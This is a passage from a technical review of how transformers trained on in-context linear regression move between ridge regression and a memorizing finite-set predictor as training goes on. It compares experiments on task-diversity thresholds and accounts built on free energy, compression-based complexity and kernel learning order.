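With 2 to 8 tasks, the new-task loss never fell below its starting value. With 16 to 64, it fell for a while, though never as low as the training-task loss, and then rose until it matched that of the finite-set predictor. With 128 to 2,048 tasks, it fell all the way to the training-task loss and agreed with ridge regression, then rose again and ended between the two predictors. From 4,096 tasks upwards, the two losses were the same throughout training, and the network still agreed with ridge regression at the end. (The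 paper's main text lists 16 to 64 tasks under "no forgetting", but its appendix describes the fall and rise.)

When its loss on new tasks was lowest, the network trained on 256 tasks matched ridge regression at every prompt length, so the agreement doesn't come from averaging over lengths. By the end of training, it was about midway between the two predictors.

Forgetting also occurred under other training setups. With 128 tasks, it appeared at several learning rates, whether or not the rate varied during training. It appeared in networks of several sizes, and with 256 or more tasks the larger networks forgot more. When Panwar and colleagues compared problems in 3, 8 and 16 dimensions at a constant signal-to-noise ratio, loss on new tasks rose most in 16 dimensions. This is consistent with the network approaching the finite-set predictor, which does worse on new tasks as the dimension grows.

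These results and the task-diversity threshold can both hold, despite seeming to conflict, because the two tests differ in sensitivity. Panwar and colleagues saw no forgetting with 2¹² or more tasks, while Raventós and colleagues put the threshold for the same network between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. Forgetting means a visible rise in loss within one run, and in these runs the learning rate falls to zero by the end, so the last steps change little. The threshold comes from comparing separate runs with different amounts of data, using a distance measure that detects much smaller changes. A network can therefore finish one run without visible forgetting, yet end further from ridge regression in a separate run with twice the data.

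### When the network is closest to ridge regression

Raventós and colleagues trained their small model, whose threshold is near 2¹¹·⁵ tasks, with 512 sequences per step and recorded its distance from ridge regression during training. When the number of tasks M is well below the threshold, the distance falls to a minimum at some step t\* and then grows. They call t\* the early stopping time, because stopping training there leaves the network closest to ridge regression.

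Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, a straight line fits the logarithm of t\* against the logarithm of M, with a slope of about 0.47. In other words,

t\* ∝ M^0.47,

so four times as many tasks delay the turn by a factor of only 1.9. The number of sequences the network has seen from each task by then is 512t\*/M, which shrinks as M grows. With four times as many tasks, the network turns away after about half as many sequences from each. This rules out the simple idea that it leaves ridge regression once it has seen every task some fixed number of times.

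A network can take much longer to complete the switch to the finite-set predictor than to begin it. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time needed to switch grows faster than linearly with M, the number of pretraining tasks.

Above 2¹⁰ tasks the law fails. It predicts that doubling M will delay the turn by a factor of about 1.4, but the distance from ridge regression falls throughout training, even in runs of two million steps. The curves above the threshold also look much like the curve of a network trained on unlimited tasks. Raventós and colleagues conclude that these networks learn in a different way, and that the threshold isn't just a sign of too little training. In support, they found that the small model's threshold stayed in the same place when they used eight times as much data.

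There are two reasons to be cautious about the break. First, as Raventós and colleagues mention, training was finite and the learning rate was declining. In the two-million-step runs, the rate fell steadily after step 250,000 and reached zero at the end, so the later steps contributed less training than their number suggests. Second, the exponent may depend on the warm-up, the first 250,000 steps, when the learning rate rises in proportion to the step number. During this period, the cumulative sum of the learning rates grows as the square of the step number. If the turns came during the warm-up, an exponent of 0.47 in steps would be about 0.94 in terms of that sum. The value 0.47 may therefore depend as much on this training schedule as on the regression problem.

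### Runs with nested task sets

Carroll and colleagues made the most detailed study of the order of events. They drew one long list of tasks and trained each network on the first M tasks, so each training set contained all the smaller ones. Every network therefore trained on the first task in the list, and the networks could be compared on the same prompts. All the networks also started from the same weights.

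Carroll and colleagues trained their two-layer network with 23 values of M from 1 to 32,768, and once with unlimited tasks. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step. The learning rate rose for the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant, so it did not damp late changes the way a declining rate did in other runs.

| Training tasks | New-task loss during training | Step with the lowest new-task loss | Closest match at the end |
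|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Lowest at or near the start | 0 to 40 | Finite-set predictor |
| 6 and 8 | Dips partway, then rises | 1,360 and 1,860 | Finite-set predictor |
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards that of ridge regression, then rises to that of the finite-set predictor | 2,570 to 14,700 | Finite-set predictor |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then rises partway | 24,900 and 29,700 | In between |
| 362 to 724 | Falls, then stays close to that of ridge regression | 28,300 to 39,900 | Ridge regression |
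| 1,024 to 32,768 | Falls until the end or nearly so | 138,000 to 150,000 | Ridge regression |

The rows for 16 to 256 tasks show transient ridge. The networks with 182 and 256 tasks may not have converged, because their training loss was still falling very slowly when the runs stopped. Carroll and colleagues report that all the others had converged.

The turn comes only after the network has seen many sequences from each training task. The network with 128 tasks did best on new tasks after 14,700 steps, when it had seen about 118,000 sequences from each of its training tasks. By then its training data contained ample evidence that only 128 tasks existed, but its predictions were still moving towards those of a method that ignores this.

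A larger M delays the turn, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, but at a different rate. Between 16 and 512 tasks, the step of lowest new-task loss grows roughly as M^0.75, but unevenly. It hardly changes between 16 and 46 tasks, then nearly triples between 46 and 64. As in their experiments, there is also a sudden jump at the upper end, here between 724 and 1,024 tasks. The existence of this jump therefore seems more robust than the exponent.

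For every M up to 724, the lowest new-task loss came while the learning rate was still rising. However, Panwar and colleagues also saw forgetting in runs without a learning-rate schedule, which is evidence against the idea that the rising rate itself drives networks away from ridge regression.

### Tracing the paths of all the runs

A loss curve shows how well a network does on new tasks but not how its answers change. Carroll and colleagues traced the answers with a method they call joint trajectory principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the answers vary most when all the training runs are analyzed together.

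They first fixed 512 prompts, all from the task that every network had trained on. For each saved state of a network, they recorded the network's guesses at all 16 positions of every prompt as a single row of 8,192 numbers. They then stacked the rows from all 24 runs, with 2,203 saved states per run, into a matrix of about 53,000 rows.

Next they subtracted each column's average from its entries. The first principal component is the direction along which the resulting rows vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first. Plotting each row by its position along these two directions gives a point in a plane, and joining the points of one run in order of training gives that network's path. Finally, they computed the answers of ridge regression and of each finite-set predictor to the same prompts and plotted them in the same plane. These answers were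 not in the matrix, so they did not affect the directions.

The first component followed the loss on the shared task, so it roughly tracked how far training had progressed. The second tracked the difference between the finite-set predictors and ridge regression. It reversed direction at the step where each network's new-task loss was lowest, although the matrix contained no prompts from new tasks.

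With few tasks, the training paths lead straight to the finite-set predictor. As the number of tasks M grows, the paths bend further towards ridge regression before turning to the finite-set predictor for that M. Above the threshold, they go to ridge regression and stay there. The paths change shape gradually as M grows, although their endpoints fall into two fairly distinct groups.

Because all 512 prompts come from a training task, the paths show something that the new-task loss does not. Even on a task it was trained on, a network passing near ridge regression predicts much as ridge regression would, without fully using the fact that the task is in the training set. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the network moves toward ridge regression because it is the simpler solution, an explanation discussed in the next section.

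### How far to trust two components

The two components account for only 27.5% of the variance in the networks' answers. Two points that coincide in the picture can therefore be far apart in the full space, and a path that seems to pass through ridge regression might not come near it. So the distances calculated from all the answers matter more than the picture. Carroll and colleagues calculated these distances at the end of training and at the step of lowest new-task loss, and used them to decide which networks approximate either predictor.

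The turns in the paths also need cautious interpretation, because this kind of analysis produces turns even from random motion. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the position along the first component follows half a cosine wave over time, and the position along the second follows a full one. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola whose turning point has no significance. Carroll and colleagues note this problem and say they trust the turns only because the new-task loss, measured on separate prompts, turns at the same time. The effect of the number of tasks, M, is further evidence. The networks started from the same weights and their states were saved at the same steps, so a general tendency to produce curves wouldn't by itself explain why M affects how far the paths bend towards ridge regression.

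The directions also depend on which states go into the matrix. Carroll and colleagues combined states taken at even intervals with states taken at logarithmic intervals, which are closer together early in training. Using only the logarithmic intervals gave similar results, but using only the even ones changed them a fair amount. The number of prompts mattered much less, with 16 giving nearly the same paths as 512. Three smaller networks behaved similarly, with slightly lower thresholds.

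The analysis is thus good evidence that the networks' paths bend towards ridge regression on the way to the finite-set predictor, but weaker evidence about the paths' exact shape. It also follows the networks' answers on only one training task, so it doesn't show whether a network moves away from ridge regression on all of its tasks at the same time.

### Networks that stop in between

A fall and rise in new-task loss isn't enough to show that a network is moving to the finite-set predictor. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the exact course of training for a single layer of linear attention that sees a fixed collection of prompts, each with its own task. The new-task loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. Linear attention can't express the finite-set predictor, so something else must cause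 the rise, and the obvious candidate is overfitting to prompts that the network sees repeatedly. That explanation doesn't apply to the transformers in the experiments above, because they received new inputs and noise in every sequence. Comparing them directly with the finite-set predictor is still better evidence of which predictor they are approaching.

That comparison is hardest to interpret for networks that end between the two predictors, such as those trained on 256 tasks in Panwar's and Carroll's experiments. Such a network might have moved partway from one predictor to the other on every task, or all the way on some tasks and not at all on others. The average over tasks can be the same in both cases.

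*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measures how many training tasks a network has stored in a related problem, where each task is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next symbol depends on the current one. For each training chain, the paper compares the network's loss with that of a predictor that estimates the chain from the prompt alone. If the network does better, it must have stored something about that chain. The share of stored chains follows an S-shaped curve during training. With more than about 256 chains, the curve levels off before it reaches all of them, and a straight-line extrapolation suggests that the network would store none beyond about 5,000. In this problem, at least, an intermediate network has specialised to some of its tasks and still treats the rest as new.

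## Does a trade-off between loss and complexity explain the order?

A network moves away from ridge regression because the finite-set predictor has a lower training loss. Panwar and colleagues suggested that training favours simple solutions, which would explain why the network learns ridge regression first, since it is simpler than a method that needs a list of M vectors. But these explanations conflict, because a preference for simplicity alone would keep the network at ridge regression, and a preference for low loss alone would rule it out from the start.

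In 2025, Carroll and colleagues and then Wurgaft and colleagues proposed that loss and complexity both matter, and that the balance shifts from simplicity to low loss as training goes on. Both groups take this shift from Bayesian statistics, using a prior over networks or predictors and treating all the training data as evidence. The finite-set and generating priors discussed so far are instead distributions over tasks, and the evidence about the task is the examples in one prompt.

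### Free energy

Carroll and colleagues use singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. Suppose that instead of training a network we did Bayesian inference on its weights θ, starting from a prior φ(θ). After n training sequences, the posterior probability of a region U of weight space is proportional to

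Z(U) = ∫ exp(−nℓₙ(θ)) φ(θ) dθ, taken over U,

where ℓₙ(θ) is the average negative log-likelihood per sequence. A region can have a large Z because it contains some weights with very low loss, or because it contains a great many weights with fairly low loss. The quantity −log Z(U) is the region's free energy, a term from physics, and a lower free energy means a higher probability. Watanabe showed that, under some technical conditions, the free energy of the region around a local minimum θ\* is

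nℓₙ(θ\*) + λ log n + smaller terms.

The number λ is the local learning coefficient. The factor exp(−nℓₙ) is negligible wherever the loss is much more than 1/n above its minimum, so Z is roughly exp(−nℓₙ(θ\*)) times the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. As n grows, this volume shrinks roughly as n^(−λ), which defines λ. The negative logarithm of the volume gives the second term, λ log n.

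If a network had one weight θ and its loss were θ², the loss would be within 1/n of its minimum when |θ| is below n^(−1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of θ⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, the bound is n^(−1/4) and λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. When each of p weights contributes its own squared term, λ is p/2, and λ log n is the penalty for extra parameters in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. Twice λ is therefore an effective parameter count. It can't exceed the actual number of parameters, and in a neural network it is usually far smaller.

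### When the preference flips

Suppose that one region of weight space implements ridge regression and another the finite-set predictor. Write Δℓ for the amount by which ridge regression's loss is higher, and Δλ for the amount by which the finite-set solution's learning coefficient is higher. If the smaller terms cancel, the log-odds in favour of the finite-set solution are

nΔℓ − Δλ log n.

The first term grows in proportion to n and the second in proportion to log n. The simpler solution therefore has the higher posterior probability until n/log n exceeds Δλ/Δℓ, after which the more accurate solution does. The example below shows how both terms change with n when the loss gap is 0.01 and the complexity gap is 50.

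| Training sequences n | Loss term, 0.01n | Complexity term, 50 log n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 610 |

The flip happens near n = 54,500. If the loss gap were a tenth as large, the flip would happen near n = 671,000. This is about 12 times later, rather than exactly 10, because log n also grows.

Both gaps depend on M. As the number of tasks grows, the two predictors' answers become more alike, so the loss gap shrinks. The finite-set solution also has more vectors to store, so its complexity should rise, while that of ridge regression stays the same. From this Carroll and colleagues derive three patterns of training:

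- With few tasks, the finite-set solution is both more accurate and simpler, so ridge regression is never favoured and the network should go straight to the finite-set predictor.
- With an intermediate number, the finite-set solution is more accurate but more complex. The network should go towards ridge regression first and turn away later, and the turn should come later for larger M.
- With many tasks, the finite-set solution is only slightly more accurate and much more complex. The flip would need so much data that the network should still be at ridge regression when training stops.

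These patterns match the runs described in the previous section, including the order of the turns. But Carroll and colleagues already knew how the runs looked when they proposed the explanation, so the match by itself is weak evidence. An independent test is whether the two gaps change with M as they must for the argument to hold.

### Measuring the complexity of a trained network

The loss gap is easy to check because both predictors have formulas. It shrinks as M grows, and each trained network has about the same loss as the predictor it resembles.

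The learning coefficient is harder to determine because it belongs to a particular set of weights in a particular network. Ridge regression as a formula doesn't have one. Carroll and colleagues therefore measured it in networks at the end of training, using those trained on few tasks to represent the finite-set solution and the one trained on unlimited tasks to represent ridge regression.

Their estimator starts at the trained weights θ\*, takes random steps that tend to stay where the loss is low, and records how much the loss rises on average:

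λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at nearby weights − loss at θ\*).

The factor nβ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. If the loss is quadratic, each direction in which it curves adds 1/(2nβ) to the average rise in loss, so multiplying by nβ gives the correct value of one half per direction. Flat directions lower the estimate because the sampler can move far along them without raising the loss. A pull towards θ\* keeps the sampler from moving to a different solution. The estimate for each network came from eight chains of 4,000 steps, excluding the first 2,500 steps of each.

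For small M, the results match the account. The coefficient of the networks that follow the finite-set predictor rises with M, and it overtakes that of the unlimited-task network at about the values of M where transient ridge begins. This is the best evidence for the account, because the coefficient is calculated without reference to new tasks or the course of training.

But the coefficient stops rising above M = 32, although the networks match the finite-set predictor up to 128 tasks. A network that stores 128 vectors should be more complex than one that stores 32. Carroll and colleagues call the plateau surprising and suggest that the networks' approximation to the finite-set predictor may be incomplete. A shrinking loss gap also delays the flip, so the account can hold without further growth in complexity, but it then lacks half of its explanation for why the flip comes later. For large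 M, where the complexity gap should matter most, no network reached the finite-set predictor, so the predictor's complexity could not be measured.

The plateau could also come from the estimator. In theory nβ should be about n/log n, which is in the hundreds of thousands for millions of sequences, but Carroll and colleagues had to use 30 to keep the sampling stable. With nβ at 30, an estimated learning coefficient of 30 means that the sampled weights have a squared error about 1 higher than the trained network, which is roughly the whole gap between the two predictors at M = 128. Such a coarse measurement could easily miss the added complexity of storing a few more tasks. The sampling chains also had not settled completely for fully trained networks with few tasks, which are the networks that represent the finite-set solution.

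Carroll and colleagues also tracked the coefficient during training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, it jumps near the step at which new-task loss is lowest, as expected if the network is moving to a more complex solution. For larger intermediate values, the jump is weak or absent. The coefficient falls late in training in all the runs, even the one with unlimited tasks, and they think this decline may hide the jump.

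### Odds between two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues leave the weights out altogether. Their approach is rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best possible response to a problem under limited resources. They treat training as the work of a learner that considers two hypotheses, the finite-set predictor and the generating-prior predictor, and updates the odds between them as data arrive. For a network trained on M tasks for N sequences, their log-odds in favour of the finite-set predictor are

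η(N, M) = γN^(1−α) ΔL(M) − ΔK(M),

where ΔL is the difference between the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks and ΔK is a difference in complexity. (They count N in training steps, but at a fixed batch size this changes only the constant γ.) The network's output should then be a weighted average,

σ(η) × finite-set answer + (1 − σ(η)) × generating-prior answer,

where σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) converts log-odds into a probability. In the one-example prompt from the first section, where the two answers are 0.88 and 0.48, log-odds of −1.1 give the finite-set predictor a weight of 0.25 and an output of 0.58. If further training raised the log-odds to 1.1, the output would be 0.78.

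The average predicts each answer a network gives, which the free-energy argument doesn't. It also implies that a network midway through the transition should give intermediate answers, whereas a learner that settles in one region of weight space would give one answer or the other.

### Where the loss term comes from

An ideal Bayesian learner would gain the same average evidence, ΔL, from every training sequence, so its log-odds would grow in proportion to N. Neural networks use their data less efficiently. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss falls towards its final value as a power law, as is common in neural network training, with an excess of A/n^α remaining at step n. To get an effective number of samples, they add up this excess over all the steps, which gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), and divide by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one update. If α were 0.5,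 a hundred times as much training would count for ten times as much evidence.

The power law has good empirical support, but converting it into a number of samples is a modelling choice. The conversion divides by a predictor's loss, which varies with M and differs between the two predictors, yet the formula includes it in the single constant γ. N^(1−α) is therefore better read as a reasonable guess at the shape of the curve than as a consequence of how networks learn.

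### Complexity as file size

The complexity term expresses a preference for simple predictors before any data arrive. In algorithmic information theory, the Kolmogorov complexity K of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it, and a standard prior gives each program a probability of about 2^(−K). Wurgaft and colleagues use 2^(−K^β), where the exponent β allows for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer. The complexity term is then

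ΔK = log 2 × (K_F^β − K_G^β),

with F for the finite-set predictor and G for the generating-prior predictor.

No algorithm can compute K in general, so they estimate it by compressing files. For each predictor, they bundle the Python code with any stored numbers it needs, compress the bundle with four standard programs, and keep the smallest result. Ridge regression needs only its code, while the finite-set predictor also needs the table of M task vectors. These vectors are random numbers, which hardly compress, so the compressed file grows almost in proportion to M.

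The exponent β has a large effect on the complexity penalty. A table of 256 tasks in eight dimensions takes 65,536 bits at 32 bits per number. Without β, the prior odds against the finite-set predictor would be around 2^65,536 to 1. If β were 0.3, the penalty would be 28 bits. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed β, the formula penalised complexity far more sharply than the networks do, and when they removed α, it moved to the finite-set predictor much too fast.

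The two accounts use similar formulas but treat complexity differently. In the free-energy formula, the penalty grows as log n because more data require the weights to be more precise. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the penalty is fixed before training because the file stores every number at the same precision, however much data there is. Their penalty can be calculated for any predictor before a network is trained, but file size contains no information about the network. The learning coefficient can be measured only in a network that already implements the solution.

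### The map and the fit

The formula puts the boundary between the two regions of the earlier M against N map at η = 0. More training raises the loss term, while more tasks lower the loss gap and increase the file size, so one boundary accounts for both trends.

To test it, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a transformer for each power of two from 4 to 4,096 tasks and recorded its answers throughout training. They then fitted α, β and γ so that the weighted average matched the transformers' answers as closely as possible on 80% of the combinations of M and N, and kept the rest for testing. They fitted the three numbers separately for each of 72 maps, which covered their three problems with different prompt lengths, dimensions and network widths. An earlier method from some of the same researchers fitted a separate weight for each combination of M and N, which would have required more than 900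 weights for many of these maps.

In regression, the formula explains on average 97% of the variance in the networks' answers. The two predictors agree on most of a long prompt from a training task, so this figure is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. In the paper's regression map, with eight dimensions and 64 examples, a rough calculation suggests that ridge regression alone would explain about 95% of the variance in the finite-set predictor's answers. A more demanding check compares the formula's weight σ(η) with the network's relative distance from the two predictors, which the fit didn't use directly. In regression, their correlation is 0.99. Three numbers are therefore enough to describe how far each network has moved between the two predictors across eleven runs.

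The formula doesn't apply from the start of training, or it would imply that an untrained network with many tasks already does ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors comes close to the network's answers. For regression, they set the cut-off at the smallest mismatch plus 10% of the range between the smallest and the largest. After that point, σ(η) can only rise with N. The formula therefore describes how a network leaves the generating-prior predictor, not how it gets there.

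### Crossover time and network width

Setting η = 0 gives the amount of training at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N\* = [ΔK(M) / (γΔL(M))]^(1/(1−α)).

As M grows, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, and the exponent outside the brackets is greater than one. With α = 0.5, doubling the ratio would quadruple the crossover time. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the time should grow faster than linearly with M. This follows from the values they fitted but not from the formula alone, since a small β makes the numerator grow slowly.

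Wurgaft and colleagues tested the prediction in the urn problem but not in regression. To see the crossover, they had to train for up to two million steps with 256 urns and ten million with 512, compared with 100,000 for smaller numbers. The crossover times grew faster than linearly, as predicted. But the last two crossovers came later than the formula predicts, so it is least accurate in the longest runs, where it has to extrapolate. They attribute the delay to the learning rate, which they lowered gradually in this experiment because doing so had made shorter runs follow the formula better. They think this benefit wears off over long training.

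Another prediction is that behaviour changes fastest near the boundary. The test that confirmed this measured how sharply the relative distance bends, but it used S-shaped curves already fitted to the data. Such curves change fastest around their midpoints by construction, so the result adds little evidence beyond the curves' good fit.

Wider networks follow the finite-set predictor up to larger numbers of tasks. When Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula at each width, β fell roughly exponentially as width grew, and they suggest that larger models penalise complexity less. This is plausible, and it would mean that scaling up a network weakens the penalty that keeps it near ridge regression. But the formula has no term for width, so it could not have predicted the size of the effect. The effect is also not universal, since widening the base model of Raventós and colleagues did not raise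 its threshold.

### Training steps are not Bayesian samples

A common objection to both accounts is that gradient descent doesn't do Bayesian inference. It follows one path through weight space and can't directly compare the volumes of distant regions. We can estimate how much gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference by taking the free-energy formula literally, counting each training sequence as one sample.

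Carroll and colleagues trained a network on 128 tasks in eight dimensions. With four, five, six and seven examples, ridge regression has no information about four, three, two and one directions respectively, which adds ten units of squared error in total. After four examples, the finite-set predictor has almost always found the right task. Dividing the ten units by 2σ² = 0.25 gives a loss gap of about 40 nats per sequence. The network has 2.65 million weights, so the complexity gap can't exceed half that, or 1.3 million. Even at that maximum, the flip to the finite-set predictor would come before 430,000 sequences, or about 420 training steps. In the experiment, the loss on new tasks kept falling until step 14,700.

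A Bayesian learner would also switch more abruptly than the networks do. In the example with a flip at 54,500 sequences, the odds go from a hundred to one in favour of the simple solution to a hundred to one against it within about a thousand sequences. The networks change over a large part of their training, and some stop partway.

So the formula can't give the time of the turn unless we replace n with something that grows much more slowly than the number of sequences. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance. They propose that training is governed by some "dynamic internal model selection" in which loss and the learning coefficient are the main factors, and say that its exact form is unknown. They cite earlier work in which small networks changed from one solution to another in ways consistent with Bayesian inference, and note that flat directions around a solution are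 known to influence the paths of dynamical systems in general. They also acknowledge that the smaller terms in the free energy may not cancel, especially when n is small. In grokking, where a network moves to a simpler solution with the same loss, those terms would have to drive the change, because the trade-off described here only produces moves towards greater complexity.

Wurgaft and colleagues address this problem directly by using an effective number of samples, which allows for a network learning much less from each sequence than an ideal learner would, but some difference remains. With a constant learning rate, the networks' movement towards the finite-set predictor often levels off early, whereas the formula predicts that it continues until the finite-set predictor has all the weight. Gradually lowering the learning rate made some runs match the formula again. In regression, this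 worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak but failed when it took 5,000. The formula doesn't take the learning-rate schedule into account, and Wurgaft and colleagues describe the levelling-off as a departure from Bayesian behaviour that their assumptions don't cover.

### What file size leaves out

Compressed file size measures how much code a programmer needs to write a predictor, which may have little to do with how easily a transformer learns it. The compression leaves out the software library that both programs use, so inverting a matrix, as ridge regression does, takes one short line of code. A transformer has to build that operation, or an approximation to it, from its layers. Wurgaft and colleagues call their assumption that the two kinds of complexity are related a crucial limitation.

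The problem affected the classification task. In 16 dimensions with few tasks, the two predictors have nearly the same loss and file size, so the formula gives neither a clear advantage, yet the networks follow the finite-set predictor closely. Remembering a few labelled items must be much easier for a transformer than copying a label from the prompt, and the file sizes don't reflect this. For those three maps, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generating-prior predictor's code by five. The fit was then good, though it still gave the finite-set predictor too little weight at some small M. This adjustment is reasonable, but it uses the networks' behaviour to set the complexity that is supposed to explain that behaviour.

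In regression, the weakness matters less for large M because the table of tasks makes up most of the file. The finite-set predictor becomes more complex as M grows, no matter how one measures the code. The exact penalty does depend on that measurement, but β can compensate for much of the error.

They suggest replacing file size with a measure that depends on the architecture, such as the local learning coefficient. That would combine the two accounts, but it would also raise the problem that Carroll and colleagues faced, because researchers cannot measure the coefficient of a solution that no network has reached.

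### Only prompts from training tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to networks' answers to prompts from their training tasks. They also measured losses on new tasks, but left extending the formula to those tasks for future work. This gap matters because the two predictors differ most on new tasks. A network could match the weighted average on training tasks and still do something else on new ones, such as relying on stored tasks only when one of them fits the prompt well. A later section discusses whether an average with the same weights for every prompt counts as Bayesian.

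### Description and derivation

Both accounts also consider only two candidates, ridge regression and the finite-set predictor. They can explain why a network might learn ridge regression first, but not why it learns ridge regression instead of some other simple predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues consider only these two because they found that other predictors, such as one that always gives the same answer, soon stop describing the networks well. That finding justifies the formula as a description, but it leaves open why the networks learn ridge regression, which is the hardest part to explain.

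Later theorists object that the account describes the transition without deriving it. Cagnetta and Christensen call it phenomenological because it assumes a power law for the loss and a bias towards short programs. For the same urn problem, they use the properties of the data to calculate how much data each predictor needs, without fitting any parameters. Turnbull and Simon also stress that their explanation of transience uses no curves fitted to training runs. For Markov chains, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* attributes one boundary to a race inside the network between groups of components that learn at different speeds.

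Wurgaft and colleagues anticipate this objection, saying that they chose a top-down account on purpose and that its accuracy with so few parameters is evidence for it. They see it as describing the forces behind the competition that others have found inside networks, and say it also covers transience in the urn problem, where the components usually thought to cause it never form. Their reply is persuasive about the direction of the trade-off, but it doesn't help predict when a new network will leave ridge regression, because α, β and γ come from networks that have already been trained. The objectors don't reject the trade-off. Cagnetta and Christensen present their theory as a complement, in which the simpler predictor still comes first as long as it noticeably lowers the loss and needs less data to learn.

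## Is ridge regression a half-learned version of the finite-set predictor?

The accounts in the previous section treat ridge regression and the finite-set predictor as rival solutions, but neither explains why the finite-set predictor's rival should be ridge regression. Turnbull and Simon think instead that a network only ever learns the finite-set predictor, but learns its simple parts first, and that those parts make up most of ridge regression. On this account, a network that does well on new tasks has underfitted, and it gets worse on them as it learns the rest of the predictor.

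They derive this for kernel machines, whose learning theorists can calculate in detail, and then test one consequence in transformers.

### Kernel regression learns in a fixed order

A kernel K(z, z′) is a formula for the similarity of two inputs. Kernel regression predicts the target for a new input as a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs, with the weights chosen to fit the training targets. Here each input z is an entire prompt written as a list of 152 numbers, which contains sixteen eight-dimensional examples, their targets and the query input. The kernel stays the same throughout training, so a kernel machine's internal features are fixed.

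An eigenfunction of the kernel is a function φ that keeps its shape when we average it over the training prompts, weighted by similarity:

E[K(z, z′)φ(z′)] = λφ(z), with the average over z′.

The number λ is its eigenvalue. We can write the target function as a sum of eigenfunctions, Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ. After N training sequences, kernel regression has on average learned a share λᵢ/(λᵢ + ζ) of component i, where ζ is the same for all components and falls as N grows. When ζ is 0.001, for example, a component with eigenvalue 0.01 is 91% learned and one with eigenvalue 0.0001 is 9% learned. Kernel regression therefore learns components with larger eigenvalues faster, whatever the target function is.

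For these kernels, the large eigenvalues belong to low-degree polynomials. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, explain why using a Gaussian kernel in one dimension. If its width s is much larger than the spread of the data, the kernel acts like linear regression on the features 1, x/s, x²/s² and so on, up to constants. Each feature is much smaller than the one before, so it contributes much less to the kernel's value. The eigenfunctions are the same powers with their overlap with lower powers removed, so x² becomes x² − 1 when x is standard normal. Karkada and colleagues also trained ordinary three-layer networks, which learn features, unlike kernels, on such polynomials. The networks learned polynomials with larger kernel eigenvalues faster.

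The training targets are noisy, and their average for a given prompt is the finite-set predictor's answer. Kernel regression therefore learns this predictor piece by piece, and ridge regression is not part of the training problem.

### Cumulants

The cumulants of a distribution are a series of statistics, each adding information that the earlier ones lack. The first is the mean, the second is the covariance, and the third, skewness, measures lopsidedness. The fourth, which Turnbull and Simon call kurtosis, is the fourth moment around the mean minus the value it would have for a Gaussian with the same covariance. Formally, the cumulants are the derivatives at t = 0 of log E[exp(t·w)].

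For a Gaussian, that logarithm is a quadratic function of t, so every cumulant after the second is zero. No other distribution has this property. A finite set of tasks has nonzero higher cumulants even if the tasks came from a Gaussian, though in that case they shrink roughly as 1/√M. The two stored tasks −0.5 and 1.5 from the first section have mean 0.5, variance 1, skewness 0 and a fourth cumulant of 1 − 3 = −2.

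Now suppose we replace the stored tasks by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, which amounts to setting all their higher cumulants to zero. The posterior mean is then

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²Ĉ⁻¹)⁻¹(Xᵀy + σ²Ĉ⁻¹w̄),

where w̄ and Ĉ are the mean and covariance of the M tasks. This is ridge regression with the sample's mean and covariance in place of zero and the identity. In the two-task example it gives 0.58 after one observation of 0.6 and 0.59 after four. Ordinary ridge regression gives 0.48 and 0.56, and the finite-set predictor gives 0.88 and 1.42. Nearly all of the pull towards the stored task 1.5 therefore comes from the higher cumulants.

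This result is exact and doesn't involve a kernel. It shows that a learner that used only the mean and covariance of its training tasks would do something very close to ridge regression. We still need to show that kernel regression learns the parts of the finite-set predictor that depend on these two statistics before it learns the others.

### The finite-set predictor, degree by degree

Every part of the finite-set predictor is an estimate of the task multiplied by the new input x, so each polynomial term contains x once and takes its other factors from the examples. Terms of even degree drop out because reversing the sign of every number in a prompt leaves the prompt equally likely but changes the sign of the right answer, while a term of even degree would keep its sign.

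To find how much of each remaining term the finite-set predictor contains, Turnbull and Simon average the target y times an eigenfunction. This equals the average of the predictor times that eigenfunction, because the predictor is the mean of y given the prompt. They can therefore work with y = w·x + ε instead of a ratio of exponentials.

At degree 1, the only useful term is x itself, and its coefficient is the mean task w̄, so the machine gives the same task estimate for every prompt.

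At degree 3, the main term is (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ)·x. With inputs of unit variance, the sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is on average Lw, so it carries information about the actual task in the prompt. If the training tasks vary equally in all directions, the estimate after this stage is

ŵ = w̄ + (Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ − Lw̄)/(L + d + 1),

with L the number of examples. The same sum appears in ridge regression as Xᵀy. Ridge regression multiplies it by (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹, which corrects for the chance that the inputs in this prompt cover some directions better than others. In a very long prompt XᵀX is close to L times the identity, so the correction is nearly a division by L, and ridge regression is nearly a polynomial of degree 3.

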